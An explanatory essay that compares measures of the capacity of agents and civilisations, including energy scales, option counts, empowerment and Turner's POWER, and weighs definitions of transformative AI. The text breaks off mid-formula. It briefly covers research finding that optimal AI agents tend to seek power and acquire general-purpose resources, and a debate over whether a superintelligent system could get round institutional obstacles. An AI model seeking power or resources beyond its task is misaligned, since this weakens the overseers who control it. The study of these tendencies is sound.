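# Measures of capacity for agents and civilisations, and how they decide which changes count as transformative

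## What do capacity and transformative change mean?

A capacity measure is a quantity that describes how much an agent or civilisation can do. Astronomers have ranked hypothetical civilisations by their power use since 1964, when the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed a scale for it. Economists add up the value of what a country produces, computer scientists count operations per second, and some historians have compared societies by the wars they could fight. Calling a technology transformative implies that it greatly changes what people can do, so the choice of measure affects which technologies qualify. A change that is huge on one measure may not appear on another, or may appear as a loss.

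For example, suppose a family replaces a 60-watt bulb with a lamp that gives the same light for 6 watts. The family's energy use falls, so it now ranks lower among households by power. Yet it can do everything it did before and has 54 watts to spare, enough to light nine more rooms. Light per watt has risen tenfold, while the amount of light in the room is unchanged. If the family uses the spare power to run nine more lamps, its energy use returns to its original level, although the technology is the same in both cases and only the family's wishes differ.

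*Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026), a preprint, makes a similar complaint about the energy scale for civilisations. The scale measures power use but not what the energy accomplishes, so a civilisation that wastes its energy ranks the same as one that puts the same power into computation. Measuring power use gives an even worse result in the lamp example, where the thrifty household ranks below its wasteful neighbour.

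### Capacity, goals, results and welfare

Capacity is what an agent or civilisation could bring about if it chose to, so it doesn't depend on what the agent or civilisation wants. Two countries with the same factories, engineers and power stations have the same capacity even if one builds hospitals and the other builds missiles.

Capacity also differs from results. A state that keeps nuclear weapons for decades without firing one has a capacity that never appears in its results. A farmer whose harvest doubles after a wet spring has a better result but no more capacity, because she could not have chosen the rain. This makes capacity hard to measure, since statisticians can record results but have to infer what somebody could have done and didn't.

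Welfare, meaning how well the members of a civilisation live, can also diverge from capacity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes futures he calls flawed realisations, in which humanity gains nearly all the technology it could ever have but gets little of value from it. In one, a small population scrapes by in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological capabilities go unused. In another, machines that lack consciousness replace people, so the civilisation is rich and capable but has no one who can enjoy it. A sound capacity measure should rank both near the top, even though this may feel wrong, because the objection concerns welfare rather than capacity.

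Whether capabilities that a population never uses count as capacity depends on why they go unused. If the survivors in the wrecked ecosystem could switch the machines on tomorrow but don't, they have the capacity. If they can't agree on who should run the machines, each of them may have the means while the group lacks the ability, and a count of machines will overstate what the group can do.

Capacity can also come from things other than machines. *Nick Bostrom an introduction draft*, a text on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a long passage in which Bostrom counts language, double-entry bookkeeping and Robert's Rules of Order (a manual for running meetings) as technologies, alongside tractors and machine guns. He includes them because he takes technology, in the widest sense, to be all the useful information that a culture can pass on. On that view, a new accounting method is as good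 a candidate for transformative change as a new engine.

### Choices inside any measure

A measure of capacity based on energy, computation or money must also specify which version of that quantity it uses, because different versions can give conflicting results.

A stock is an amount at one moment, while a flow is an amount per unit of time. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026), written by an electrical engineer, uses both and tries to rank civilisations by the operations they can perform on matter. It rates computation by operations per second, a flow, and memory by the number of bits held, a stock. Humanity's memory comes to roughly 10<sup>23</sup> bits, extrapolated from an older census. Neither figure can be worked out from the other. Stock and flow differ greatly when a civilisation saves energy. Bostrom points out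 that the best use of most of the energy within humanity's eventual reach might be to store it until the universe is older and colder, when some computations would take less energy. A civilisation that did this would have an enormous stock of energy but use very little of it per second for an extremely long time.

Capacity can be measured as a total or as an average per person. Gurses takes the world's energy supply in 2025 to be 600.3 exajoules, an average of 1.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, or about 2,400 watts for each of some eight billion people. If population and energy supply both doubled, the total would double but the figure per person would not change. The total better indicates whether a civilisation could dam a great river or build a fleet of spacecraft, while the figure per person is closer to what an ordinary person can do. Neither reveals much about how energy is distributed, since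 the average could be 2,400 watts even if a few people controlled most of the supply.

Potential capacity is the most that resources would allow if all of them went to one use, and realised capacity is the part that people actually put to that use. Gurses bases his scale on potential capacity, measured as the operations per second a civilisation could perform if its whole power supply went to them. Data centres took about 0.7% of the world's energy supply in 2025, including the losses Gurses adds for generating and delivering their electricity, so on energy alone potential capacity is some 140 times realised capacity. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) makes the same kind of estimate for computing. It multiplies 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts by an assumed 10<sup>12</sup> arithmetic operations per joule to get 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second, which it equates with two billion human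 brains. The paper attributes the gap between this maximum and actual computing mostly to how people allocate energy, and only in small part to physical limits.

That conclusion seems premature, because someone would have to make the chips, and neither calculation includes the number of devices in existence. A civilisation that sent all its energy to computers would also have none for farms, heating or the mines that supply the chip factories. Potential capacity in this sense is therefore a long-run upper limit, useful for comparing civilisations but rather misleading as a guide to what one of them could do next year. The limits for different uses also cannot be added together, because the same watt cannot both run a processor and smelt steel. Gurses avoids adding them within his own scale by keeping separate figures for computation, storage, communication and construction, and taking the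 largest as a civilisation's overall capacity.

Another choice is whether to measure capacity in absolute terms or relative to rivals. If two hostile states both double their arsenals, each can destroy twice as much but neither is more likely to win, so their absolute capacity has grown while their relative capacity is unchanged. Humanity as a whole has no known rival, so only the absolute measure makes much sense for it, but the leaders of a firm, an army or a state often care more about the relative one.

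Finally, a change can affect the level of a quantity or its rate of growth. Suppose energy use grows by 2.3% a year. One invention immediately doubles energy use without changing the growth rate, while another doubles the growth rate. For about thirty years, the first invention leads to higher energy use. After that, the second does, by a growing margin. People who judge early will tend to miss changes in the growth rate.

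These five choices, each with two options, give 32 versions of any measure. Most are of no interest, but a claim that some technology has multiplied human capacity by ten is incomplete until its author says which version increased.

### Published meanings of "transformative"

Much of the recent effort to define "transformative" comes from people thinking about artificial intelligence, although their definitions mostly borrow from economic history and could apply to any technology. The usual starting point is the definition in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Karnofsky (2016) wrote for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation. To find the causes with the highest imaginable stakes, Karnofsky asked which developments in history had been the most significant and whether anything ahead could compare. He chose the agricultural and industrial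 revolutions, and defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" those two. *Transformative development*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same standard to developments of every sort.

Karnofsky admits that this leaves a great deal of room for judgment, and he offers a second, more detailed definition with three ways to qualify:

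- AI systems could be capable of doing everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- They could be capable of performing the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of all wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- An AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself become the main driver.

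Only the condition about jobs includes numbers. The other two depend on the comparison with the two revolutions, so they are vague in the same way.

Karnofsky also says that neither definition strictly implies the other. This is at least partly because his short definition concerns results in the world, while the long one's conditions about science and jobs concern capacity, or what systems are able to do. He notes that systems able to do research unaided might never do it that way. Similarly, machines that could take over most jobs at a competitive price would satisfy the long definition even if every government banned them and no transition occurred. The LessWrong forum entry *Transformative AI* explains that terms like "superintelligence" name abilities, while "transformative AI" names effects. This is right about Karnofsky's short definition but only partly right about his long one.

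Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who heard of a transition comparable to the industrial revolution imagined a much smaller change than Open Philanthropy intended. To correct them, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On these charts, the change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death or the two world wars. The charts convey the intended size better than words had, but they omit the agricultural revolution, the other yardstick, because most of it took place before recorded history. The six measures also mix what people could do with how well they lived, so the charts don't show which of these a new development would have to change.

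The political scientist Allan Dafoe deliberately set a lower threshold. In his research agenda *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) calls advanced AI transformative if it could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". His meaning falls between the everyday reorganisation of industries and "revolutionary impacts", his term for changes on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. He chose the lower threshold partly because large changes start small. He writes that the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people.

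Dafoe gives no figure for "radical". His definition joins welfare, wealth and power with "or", so a development can qualify through any one of them. Power is largely relative. One danger Dafoe lists is that control shifts from the public to elites and leaders, helped by surveillance and autonomous weapons. Such a shift would be transformative by his definition, even though it could leave a country's total energy use, computing and output unchanged.

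In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) argue that all the definitions of transformative AI in use at the time were ambiguous. They ask what counts as a radical change, and what would make a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Another proposal defines transformative AI as going beyond a narrow task but falling short of superintelligence, and they ask what lies between the two. They instead split the term into three levels. All three require what they call practically irreversible change, which no group could undo, whatever its will, knowledge and resources.

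A *narrowly transformative* technology could cause such change mainly in a single domain. Their example is nuclear weapons, which permanently altered the calculations of great powers but had only a modest influence on most other parts of life. A *transformative* technology has effects broad enough to reach most important aspects of life and society, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One sign of such a technology is a rise in productivity across the whole economy. At the top level, a *radically transformative* technology has effects that are also extreme, meaning that they either radically shift the metrics people use to track human progress and well-being or reverse social trends that had seemed permanent. Their examples are the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and they plot average output and war-making capacity over some four thousand years to show the break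 at the industrial revolution.

This improves on a single word, since people who disagree about whether something is transformative can at least find out whether they disagree about its breadth or its extremity. But the criteria are still qualitative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do not say how many aspects of life count as most of the important ones, or how far a metric must move. Irreversibility alone is also a weak filter. They illustrate lock-in with the QWERTY keyboard, which has survived since the 1870s although many consider it a poor layout. It would be very hard to dislodge, yet hardly anyone would call it transformative, so whether a change counts depends largely on judging whether its domain is important enough. Requiring irreversibility can also exclude too much. A technology that multiplied output for a century and then vanished would not qualify, however much people could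 do in the meantime.

Bostrom defines capacity relative to a maximum, whereas the others use a precedent. He defines *technological maturity* as the attainment of capabilities that allow a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum that is feasible. A mature civilisation could presumably settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build extremely powerful computers. The definition requires both economic productivity and control over nature, but Bostrom gives no unit for either. Since nobody knows the maximum, nobody can say how far off it is, and a change as large as the industrial revolution might cover half the remaining distance or almost none of it.

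Maturity also differs from size. Bostrom explains that what an economy can produce depends on its technology and its resources. A civilisation that reached maturity would start with one planet and perhaps some of its neighbourhood. Because nothing travels faster than light, it would need billions of years to gather even 1% of the resources it could eventually reach. A newly mature civilisation could therefore rank low on a scale of energy use despite having reached the limits of technology.

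### A working test

These definitions describe in some detail what kind of change qualifies, but specify little about how much change is needed or over what time. A simple test can make these requirements explicit. A development passes the test on a given measure if it raises that measure by a stated factor above its earlier trend within a stated period. Anyone applying the test must choose the measure, the trend, the factor and the period. The test does not come from any of the works above, and is used here only to compare measures on equal terms.

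For example, Gurses finds that humanity's score on the Kardashev index, a logarithmic scale of power on which 0.1 stands for a factor of ten, has risen by 0.001 a year since 1950. A rise of 0.001 multiplies power by 10<sup>0.01</sup>, or 1.023, so energy use has grown by about 2.3% a year. Over 50 years, that trend would multiply energy use by 10<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 3.16. If the factor is set at ten, energy use after 50 years would have to be ten times the trend level. That is about 32 times the starting level, a rise from today's 1.9 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts to roughly 6 × 10<sup>14</sup>. A tenfold rise from today's level would fall well short, because the trend alone would more than triple energy use.

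The period matters more than one might expect, as the arithmetic for three lengths of time makes plain.

| Period | Rise if the trend continues | Rise needed to stand tenfold above trend | Yearly growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.6 times | 16 times | 14.8% |
| 50 years | 3.2 times | 32 times | 7.2% |
| 200 years | 100 times | 1,000 times | 3.5% |

Over two centuries, growth at about 1.5 times the trend rate is enough for a change to count as transformative. Over twenty years, reaching the same factor requires growth at more than six times the trend rate. Two people could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether a change is transformative, because one is thinking in decades and the other in centuries.

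The trend must be chosen just as carefully. Had energy use been growing at 1% a year, the 50-year mark would be a sixteenfold rise, half of what the actual trend requires. And if the trend is taken from the years when the development was having its effect, it already includes the effect the test is meant to detect. Gurses calculates that the energy needed for one logic operation has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since 1950, an improvement of several hundred billion times. If that fall had been perfectly even, it would show no departure from a trend based on the same decades. The baseline therefore has to come from before the technology arrived, and for old technologies the data from that period are often poor.

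If lighting had stayed equally inefficient for the previous 50 years, the new lamp counts as transformative when capacity is measured by light per watt and the factor is set at ten. It does not count when capacity is measured by energy use, because the lamp lowers energy use.

Passing the test shows that a quantity rose, but not what raised it. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that there is no clear evidence or consensus that any single technology caused a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Steam power is a candidate for the industrial revolution, but scholars do not agree on how much it did by itself, and such changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies interacting with other conditions in society. When several inventions arrive together, the test can be applied to the cluster, but working out how much each one contributed takes separate historical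 evidence.

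## Can an agent's capacity be defined without naming a resource?

The most direct way to define an agent's capacity is to list every outcome it can bring about, ignoring the means, such as energy, money and computing. This list is the agent's *option set*. One agent has more capacity than another if its option set contains everything in the other's and at least one more outcome.

Suppose travellers A and B each have a ticket for one train journey. A's station has trains to three towns, and B's has trains to two. If B's two towns are among A's three, A can go anywhere B can and to one more town, so the definition ranks A above B wherever they want to go. If A's trains instead go to three inland towns and B's go to the coast and the mountains, neither set of destinations contains the other, and the definition doesn't rank the two travellers. Mathematicians call such a rule a partial ordering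 because it ranks only some pairs.

Most interesting pairs of option sets are unranked. In 1600 a sailor on Mauritius could eat a dodo, but nobody can today because the bird died out in the 17th century. Today's option set therefore does not contain that of 1600, even though it adds vaccines, aircraft and computers. Losing even one minor option is enough to block the ranking. Claiming that humanity has gained capacity since 1600 requires weighing the gains against the losses, which takes a rule that can rank every pair.

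### Counting the options

Economists met the same problem when they tried to compare how much freedom people have. Slides by Ryan (2012) describe the usual approach. There is a finite list of possible outcomes, and every non-empty selection from that list is a menu. The task is to find a rule for deciding, for any two menus, whether one offers at least as much freedom as the other. Economists state axioms that a reasonable rule should obey, then work out which rules obey them all.

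Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved a striking result of this kind in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. They introduced three axioms, each of them plausible, and showed that the only ranking that satisfies all three is a bare count of the options. In their usual form, the axioms are:

- Any two menus with a single option each offer equal freedom, since neither leaves any choice.
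- A menu of two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of those two.
- Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they compare.

The proof works as follows for the travellers, where A's menu of towns is {*p*, *q*, *r*} and B's is {*x*, *y*}. By the axiom on single options, {*p*} ties with {*x*}. Adding *q* to both menus preserves the tie, so {*p*, *q*} ties with {*x*, *q*}. Similarly, {*q*} ties with {*y*}, and adding *x* to both makes {*x*, *q*} tie with {*x*, *y*}. So {*p*, *q*} ties with B's whole menu. Since {*q*, *r*} beats {*q*}, adding *p* to both shows that {*p*, *q*, *r*} beats {*p*, *q*}. A's menu of three towns therefore beats B's menu of two. Similar steps work for menus of any size.

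Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle", so the theorem is perhaps best read as a warning about its axioms. The main problem seems to be the axiom about adding a new option. Suppose one menu contains only a red bus and another only a car, and a blue bus is added to each. The second menu now offers a new way to travel, while the first has gained almost nothing. Under the axiom, a measure of choice cannot reflect this difference.

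The count also depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. A heating dial that runs from 15 to 25 degrees offers 11 outcomes in whole degrees and 101 in tenths, although the householder can do the same things with it in both cases.

### Empowerment

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure that also takes account of how reliably actions lead to outcomes. Their idea, which *Empowerment* (2013) introduces at length, is to treat the world as a communication channel. The agent puts a signal into the channel by acting and reads the result later through its sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information that the agent's actions could carry to its later sensor readings:

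empowerment = max<sub>*p*(*u*)</sub> *I*(*U*; *Y*)

Here *U* is the action, *Y* is the later sensor reading, and *p*(*u*) is the probability that the agent takes action *u*. *I*(*U*; *Y*) is the mutual information, the number of bits the reading gives about the action. It is the average of log<sub>2</sub>[*p*(*y*|*u*)/*p*(*y*)] over all pairs of action and reading, where *p*(*y*|*u*) is the probability of reading *y* after action *u*, and *p*(*y*) is the overall probability of reading *y*. "Max" means the calculation uses the *p*(*u*) that makes *I*(*U*; *Y*) largest, regardless of how the agent actually behaves.

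If each action always leads to a different outcome, the reading identifies the action. The information is then greatest when all the actions are equally likely, and equals log<sub>2</sub> *N* bits for *N* outcomes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives this value for perfect control over *N* distinguishable states, and zero bits for an agent whose actions have no effect. Agent A therefore has log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of empowerment, and B has log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit.

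When actions are reliable, empowerment is just the count on a logarithmic scale, but the two measures differ when actions are unreliable. If B's trains go to the wrong town one time in ten, B can still reach both towns, so the count remains 2, but empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53 bits. If the trains go to either town at random, empowerment falls to zero.

An agent's capacity can depend as much on what it knows as on what it controls. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) distinguishes general empowerment, which averages over possible states of the world before calculating the channel capacity, from context-dependent empowerment, which calculates it for each state and then averages. For example, a light switch might be wired normally in half of all houses and upside down in the other half. In any particular house the switch gives full control, so context-dependent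 empowerment is 1 bit. General empowerment is zero because, across all houses, the light is equally likely to be on or off for either switch position.

*Active Inference* (2026), which applies empowerment to AI systems, makes a similar distinction between *objective* empowerment, the control an agent could have in principle, and *subjective* empowerment, the control it believes it has. A prisoner who wrongly thinks the cell door is locked has more objective than subjective empowerment. For civilisations, objective empowerment seems closer to what people mean by capacity, but subjective empowerment may better predict what people will try.

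Empowerment also counts influence only if the agent can observe it, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out. A doctor who cures a patient and never hears of it has changed the world without adding to her empowerment. This restriction makes sense for a robot that has to learn from its own sensors, but it leaves out too much for a civilisation whose waste might alter the climate a thousand years later.

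### POWER: the average over goals

Alexander Turner, a computer scientist, and his co-authors bring goals into the measure. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a view in philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function, which gives each state of the world a number for how good it is. They take the best that the agent could achieve for each goal, then average over goals:

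POWER<sub>*D*</sub>(*s*, *γ*) = [(1 − *γ*)/*γ*] × E<sub>*R*∼*D*</sub>[*V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, *γ*) − *R*(*s*)]

The agent starts in state *s*. The discount rate *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later is worth compared with the same reward now. *R* is a reward function, *D* is a probability distribution over reward functions, and E is the average over *D*. *V*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*, *γ*) is the highest total discounted reward that any course of action from *s* could bring. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*) because the agent has no control over its starting state, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

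Suppose a traveller takes one train and then stays in the chosen town, which gives reward *r* at every later step. The total is *γr* + *γ*<sup>2</sup>*r* + ..., or *γr*/(1 − *γ*), and the factor in front of the POWER formula reduces this to *r*. POWER is therefore the average reward of the best town within reach. If *n* towns are within reach and each town's reward is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that all *n* rewards fall below *x* is *x*<sup>*n*</sup>, so the average of the largest is *n*/(*n* + 1). Agent A scores 3/4, agent B scores 2/3, and a traveller with only one train scores 1/2.

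POWER also depends on whether an agent can stay in the places it reaches. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can stay where it is or move back and forth between two places, but can't stay at the second. With the same kind of rewards, it scores [2/3 + *γ*/2]/(1 + *γ*). If the agent cares about the distant future almost as much as the present, this is about 0.58. An agent that could stay at either place would score 0.67, although a count of reachable places would be two for both agents.

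### When the options are nearly the same

Suppose now that A's three trains all stop in the same suburb, at stations a few streets apart, while B can still choose between the coast and the mountains. Most people would say B has more choice.

| Measure | A, three different towns | B, two different towns | A, three stations in one suburb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Empowerment | 1.58 bits | 1 bit | 1.58 bits if the sensors distinguish the stations, 0 if they don't |
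| POWER | 3/4 | 2/3 | 3/4 if rewards are independent, 1/2 if the stations share one reward |

The count misleads, and it has no adjustable setting. Empowerment gives the sensible answer only if the sensors are poor. If they misidentify A's station more than about one time in ten, with the errors split equally between the other two stations, A falls below 1 bit and B comes out ahead. More accurate sensors would put A back in the lead, even though the suburb would be no more varied.

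A designer can avoid this by choosing what the sensor registers. A sensor that registered only "suburb", "coast" or "mountains" would give A zero bits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice with a matrix that selects the parts of the future state an agent seeks to control. But the designer must then decide which differences matter, and that is a judgment about goals, which empowerment was supposed to avoid.

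POWER handles similarity through the distribution of rewards. Someone who dislikes one street in the suburb will probably dislike the next, so the three rewards should rise and fall together. Suppose that the three stations share a single reward with probability *q*, and that their rewards are otherwise independent. A's score is then 3/4 − *q*/4, which falls below B's 2/3 when *q* exceeds one third, so moderate similarity is enough to reverse the ranking. Assuming independent rewards makes the calculation easiest, but here it is just as misleading as the count.

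The scales also differ in how far they can rise, which matters for the working test from the previous section. With the factor set at ten, B would need 20 towns to pass on the count and 1,024 towns, or 10 bits, to pass on empowerment. On POWER with independent uniform rewards, B could never pass, because its score starts at 2/3 and cannot exceed 1. Even a prisoner who went from one option to a million would not quite double his score. A test that requires a multiple therefore makes little sense on POWER, although the scale works well for ranking.

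### Whose goals?

Calculating POWER requires choosing a distribution over goals, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can reverse any ranking that doesn't follow from containment. For example, if the distribution puts all its weight on the goal of being in a dead end that the agent can never leave, that dead end receives the highest possible POWER.

They respond by asking what holds for most distributions. One option set contains a copy of another if renaming the states in the second would place it inside the first. The larger set then has at least as much POWER for most distributions. This extends ordinary containment to agents whose options don't overlap. A's three towns contain a copy of B's two, so A should usually have at least as much POWER as B.

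The suburb example shows what "most" means here. There are five towns, three for A and two for B. Suppose that three of the five share a single reward and the other two have independent rewards. There are ten ways to choose the three. A has more POWER in three of them, the two tie in six, and B has more in one, the suburb case, where A's three towns share the reward. The theorem is correct, but "most" refers to the number of ways to assign rewards to states, regardless of how likely each way is. Somebody who knows how the towns actually resemble each other should use that knowledge.

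Scoring each agent on its own goal instead of taking an average avoids the need for a distribution, but it creates a worse problem, because an agent could then gain capacity simply by wanting less. Suppose A wants to reach the sea, but none of its trains go there, while a neighbour with no trains wants only to stay at home. The neighbour achieves its goal and A does not, so the neighbour scores higher. Scoring both on a single goal, such as reaching the sea, allows a comparison, but only of how well they could achieve that goal.

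### Human power in the presence of machines

Recent work has applied these ideas to the question of how much control people keep when AI systems act around them. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare empowerment with a measure of human power that Heitzig and Potham proposed. That measure starts from a list of goals that a person might hold. For each goal *g* it takes *C*(*g*), the probability that the person would reach *g* if she pursued it, with a possible discount for delay. It then combines them:

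individual power = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *C*(*g*)<sup>*ζ*</sup>

The exponent *ζ* sets how much reliability matters, and Heitzig and Potham's axioms require it to be greater than 1. With *ζ* = 2, someone who can certainly reach either of two goals has log<sub>2</sub> 2 = 1 bit. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals has log<sub>2</sub>(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits, although both would average two successes if they tried each of their goals once. For the travellers, whose trains are reliable, the formula again gives 1.58 bits and 1 bit, as long as the listed goals are the five towns.

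Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built a case where the two measures disagree. A person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act, and a robot decides which controls respond to her. The robot can connect seven toggles that have nothing to do with her goals. At each step she can then flip one toggle or none, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The robot can instead connect the controls that lead to her goals. She can then reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none at all, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would connect the toggles, and she would be unable to reach any of her goals.

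This case is extreme by design, so they also simulated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, where every outcome was a possible goal and no control was useless. They ranked the states by empowerment and by a score that rises with individual power. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The measures often agreed, but even in these environments a designer couldn't safely replace one with the other.

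They also studied *goal revelation*, the information an observer gains about a person's goal by watching what happens. Suppose a device with two functions does what its user intends nine times in ten and otherwise fails, and someone swaps the functions without telling her. The observer can still learn 0.9 bits about her goal, but she now never gets what she wants. Renaming the outcomes doesn't change the amount of information, so measures that depend only on information can't detect this loss. Heitzig and Potham's measure detects it because it models how the person actually behaves, and a user who hasn't noticed the swap will keep pressing the wrong button.

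Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a lower limit on revelation for monitoring real systems. An operator could calculate it from logs, using how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing and how often they would achieve it by chance. With four goals, a success rate of 90% and a chance rate of 25%, the limit is 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. The figure depends on who wrote the list of goals and how well the logs are labelled. People who consistently fail can also produce a positive figure, because failing more often than chance is informative, so an operator would need to look at the success rate as well.

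### Intelligence and power

Empowerment and POWER both describe what a position offers to an agent that uses it perfectly, so agents in the same position get the same score regardless of their intelligence. This separation of intelligence from power has become a point of dispute about AI.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay on AI as "normal technology", argue that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure because it has no clear definition across species and doesn't fit on a single scale. They divide the idea into "capability and power" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They say that power, "the ability to modify one's environment", is what matters for the effects of AI, and they study it by asking how technology has changed humanity's power. In a follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that human ability depends more on mastery of tools than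 on biology, so a better AI system can make people more able too. They also argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, where improving its design can't remove them.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to the point about scales with a parody from an earlier paper. Size has no single definition either, since a long thin snake is larger than a person in one sense and smaller in another, yet a jumbo jet is plainly larger than a person. Likewise, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even if nobody can say whether he was cleverer than Einstein. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that intelligence isn't one number and may not always turn directly into power, but answers that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is still clear.

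On measurement, the reply seems right. A partial ordering can leave Mozart and Einstein unranked against each other and still place both above the shrew. The travellers show that power fits on a single scale no better than intelligence does, so the difficulty of measuring intelligence is no reason to prefer power. But cases as extreme as the shrew may not be typical. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman performance in others. As long as they do, neither the human nor the machine has all of the other's abilities, and the question of which is more intelligent has no general answer.

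Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about relevance still holds after this reply, since a mind that could change nothing would have no effects. But intelligence can increase power even when resources stay the same. Anyone standing at a safe with a three-digit lock can physically enter any of the 1,000 codes, but if the lock allows only one attempt, only a person who can work out the code can reliably open it. The two sides disagree about how many of the world's obstacles resemble that lock. AI Futures Project expects a superintelligent system to get round many obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor expect experiments, institutions and the need to coordinate to keep limiting the pace of change. This is an empirical question, so choosing a definition of power can't settle it.

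### Why resources serve as stand-ins

Nobody can list a civilisation's option set, let alone agree on a distribution of goals for it. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* describes channel capacity as notoriously demanding to compute, even for artificial agents. In practice people measure resources instead, and containment explains why this often works.

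Suppose the train fares from one station to four towns are £4, £9, £13 and £18. A traveller with £10 can reach two towns. With £20 she can reach all four, so the larger option set contains the smaller one. The number of towns she can reach rises from 2 to 4, her empowerment from 1 bit to 2, and her POWER with independent uniform rewards from 2/3 to 4/5. Under any other distribution of goals, her POWER could stay the same but never fall, because the best of four towns is at least as good as the best of two of them. If a resource only ever adds options, we can say that more of it means more capacity without knowing what its owner wants.

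A useful resource helps agents with many different aims. Turner and colleagues use the saying "money is power" because money helps with many goals, whereas a person in physical restraints can pursue hardly any. They connect this to Bostrom's thesis that some things improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals, so agents that want different things will tend to seek the same means. Energy, time and computation are examples of such means.

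The argument holds only when everything else is equal. A family with efficient lamps, as in the earlier example, can light more rooms with less power. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* accounts for such differences by dividing empowerment by the energy an agent uses, which gives bits of control per joule. Some options don't depend on the resource. For example, no amount of money can buy dodo meat, because dodos are extinct.

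Another weakness of money as a measure is that what it buys depends on how much other people have. A traveller whose money doubles can go further, but if everybody's money doubles, fares will probably double too and nobody will go further. A joule can lift the same weight to the same height however much energy other people have.

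## How much does energy use tell us about what a civilisation can do?

Astronomers and historians often compare civilisations by energy use because a joule is the same amount of work in any society. In *Power to the People* (2013), a history of energy in Europe, Kander, Malanima and Warde start from the fact that every action transforms energy, so a step, a loaf of bread and a railway journey can all be measured in joules. They count food as energy because much of what people ate before industrialisation fuelled their muscles, just as fodder fuelled horses and oxen. Anyone who knows roughly how many people and animals a society had, and how much wood it burned, can estimate its energy use even if it left no accounts.

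Energy use might even be visible from other stars. Nearly all the energy a civilisation uses ends up as heat, whatever its purpose, and warm objects glow in the infrared. A survey published in 2015 looked for this glow in about 100,000 galaxies and found no clear case of a civilisation turning more than 85% of its galaxy's starlight into heat. Ćirković (2016), who reviewed half a century of work on the Kardashev scale, suspects the scale has lasted because it focuses on what astronomers could detect. He describes it as a rule of thumb for planning searches and warns against reading it as a theory of alien civilisations.

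### Kardashev's types and the K index

In 1964 Kardashev wanted to know how powerful a signal from another civilisation would have to be for ordinary radio telescopes to pick it up. The answer was far beyond any transmitter on Earth, so he sorted civilisations by the power they might have available:

- **Type I** has a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth", which he put at 4 × 10<sup>12</sup> watts.
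- **Type II** can harness the energy of its own star, about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, for instance by surrounding the star with collectors (a Dyson sphere).
- **Type III** has energy on the scale of its own galaxy, about 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> watts.

Civilisations like ours would listen for broadcasts from Types II and III. Kardashev calculated that if energy use grew by 1% a year from its 1964 level, humanity would reach Type II in about 3,200 years and Type III in about 5,800.

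The gaps between the types are so wide that almost any change in human history disappears inside one of them. In 1973 the astronomer Carl Sagan therefore suggested decimal steps, with Type 1.0 at 10<sup>16</sup> watts and each further 0.1 standing for a factor of ten. The usual formula for this index is

K = (log<sub>10</sub> *P* − 6)/10

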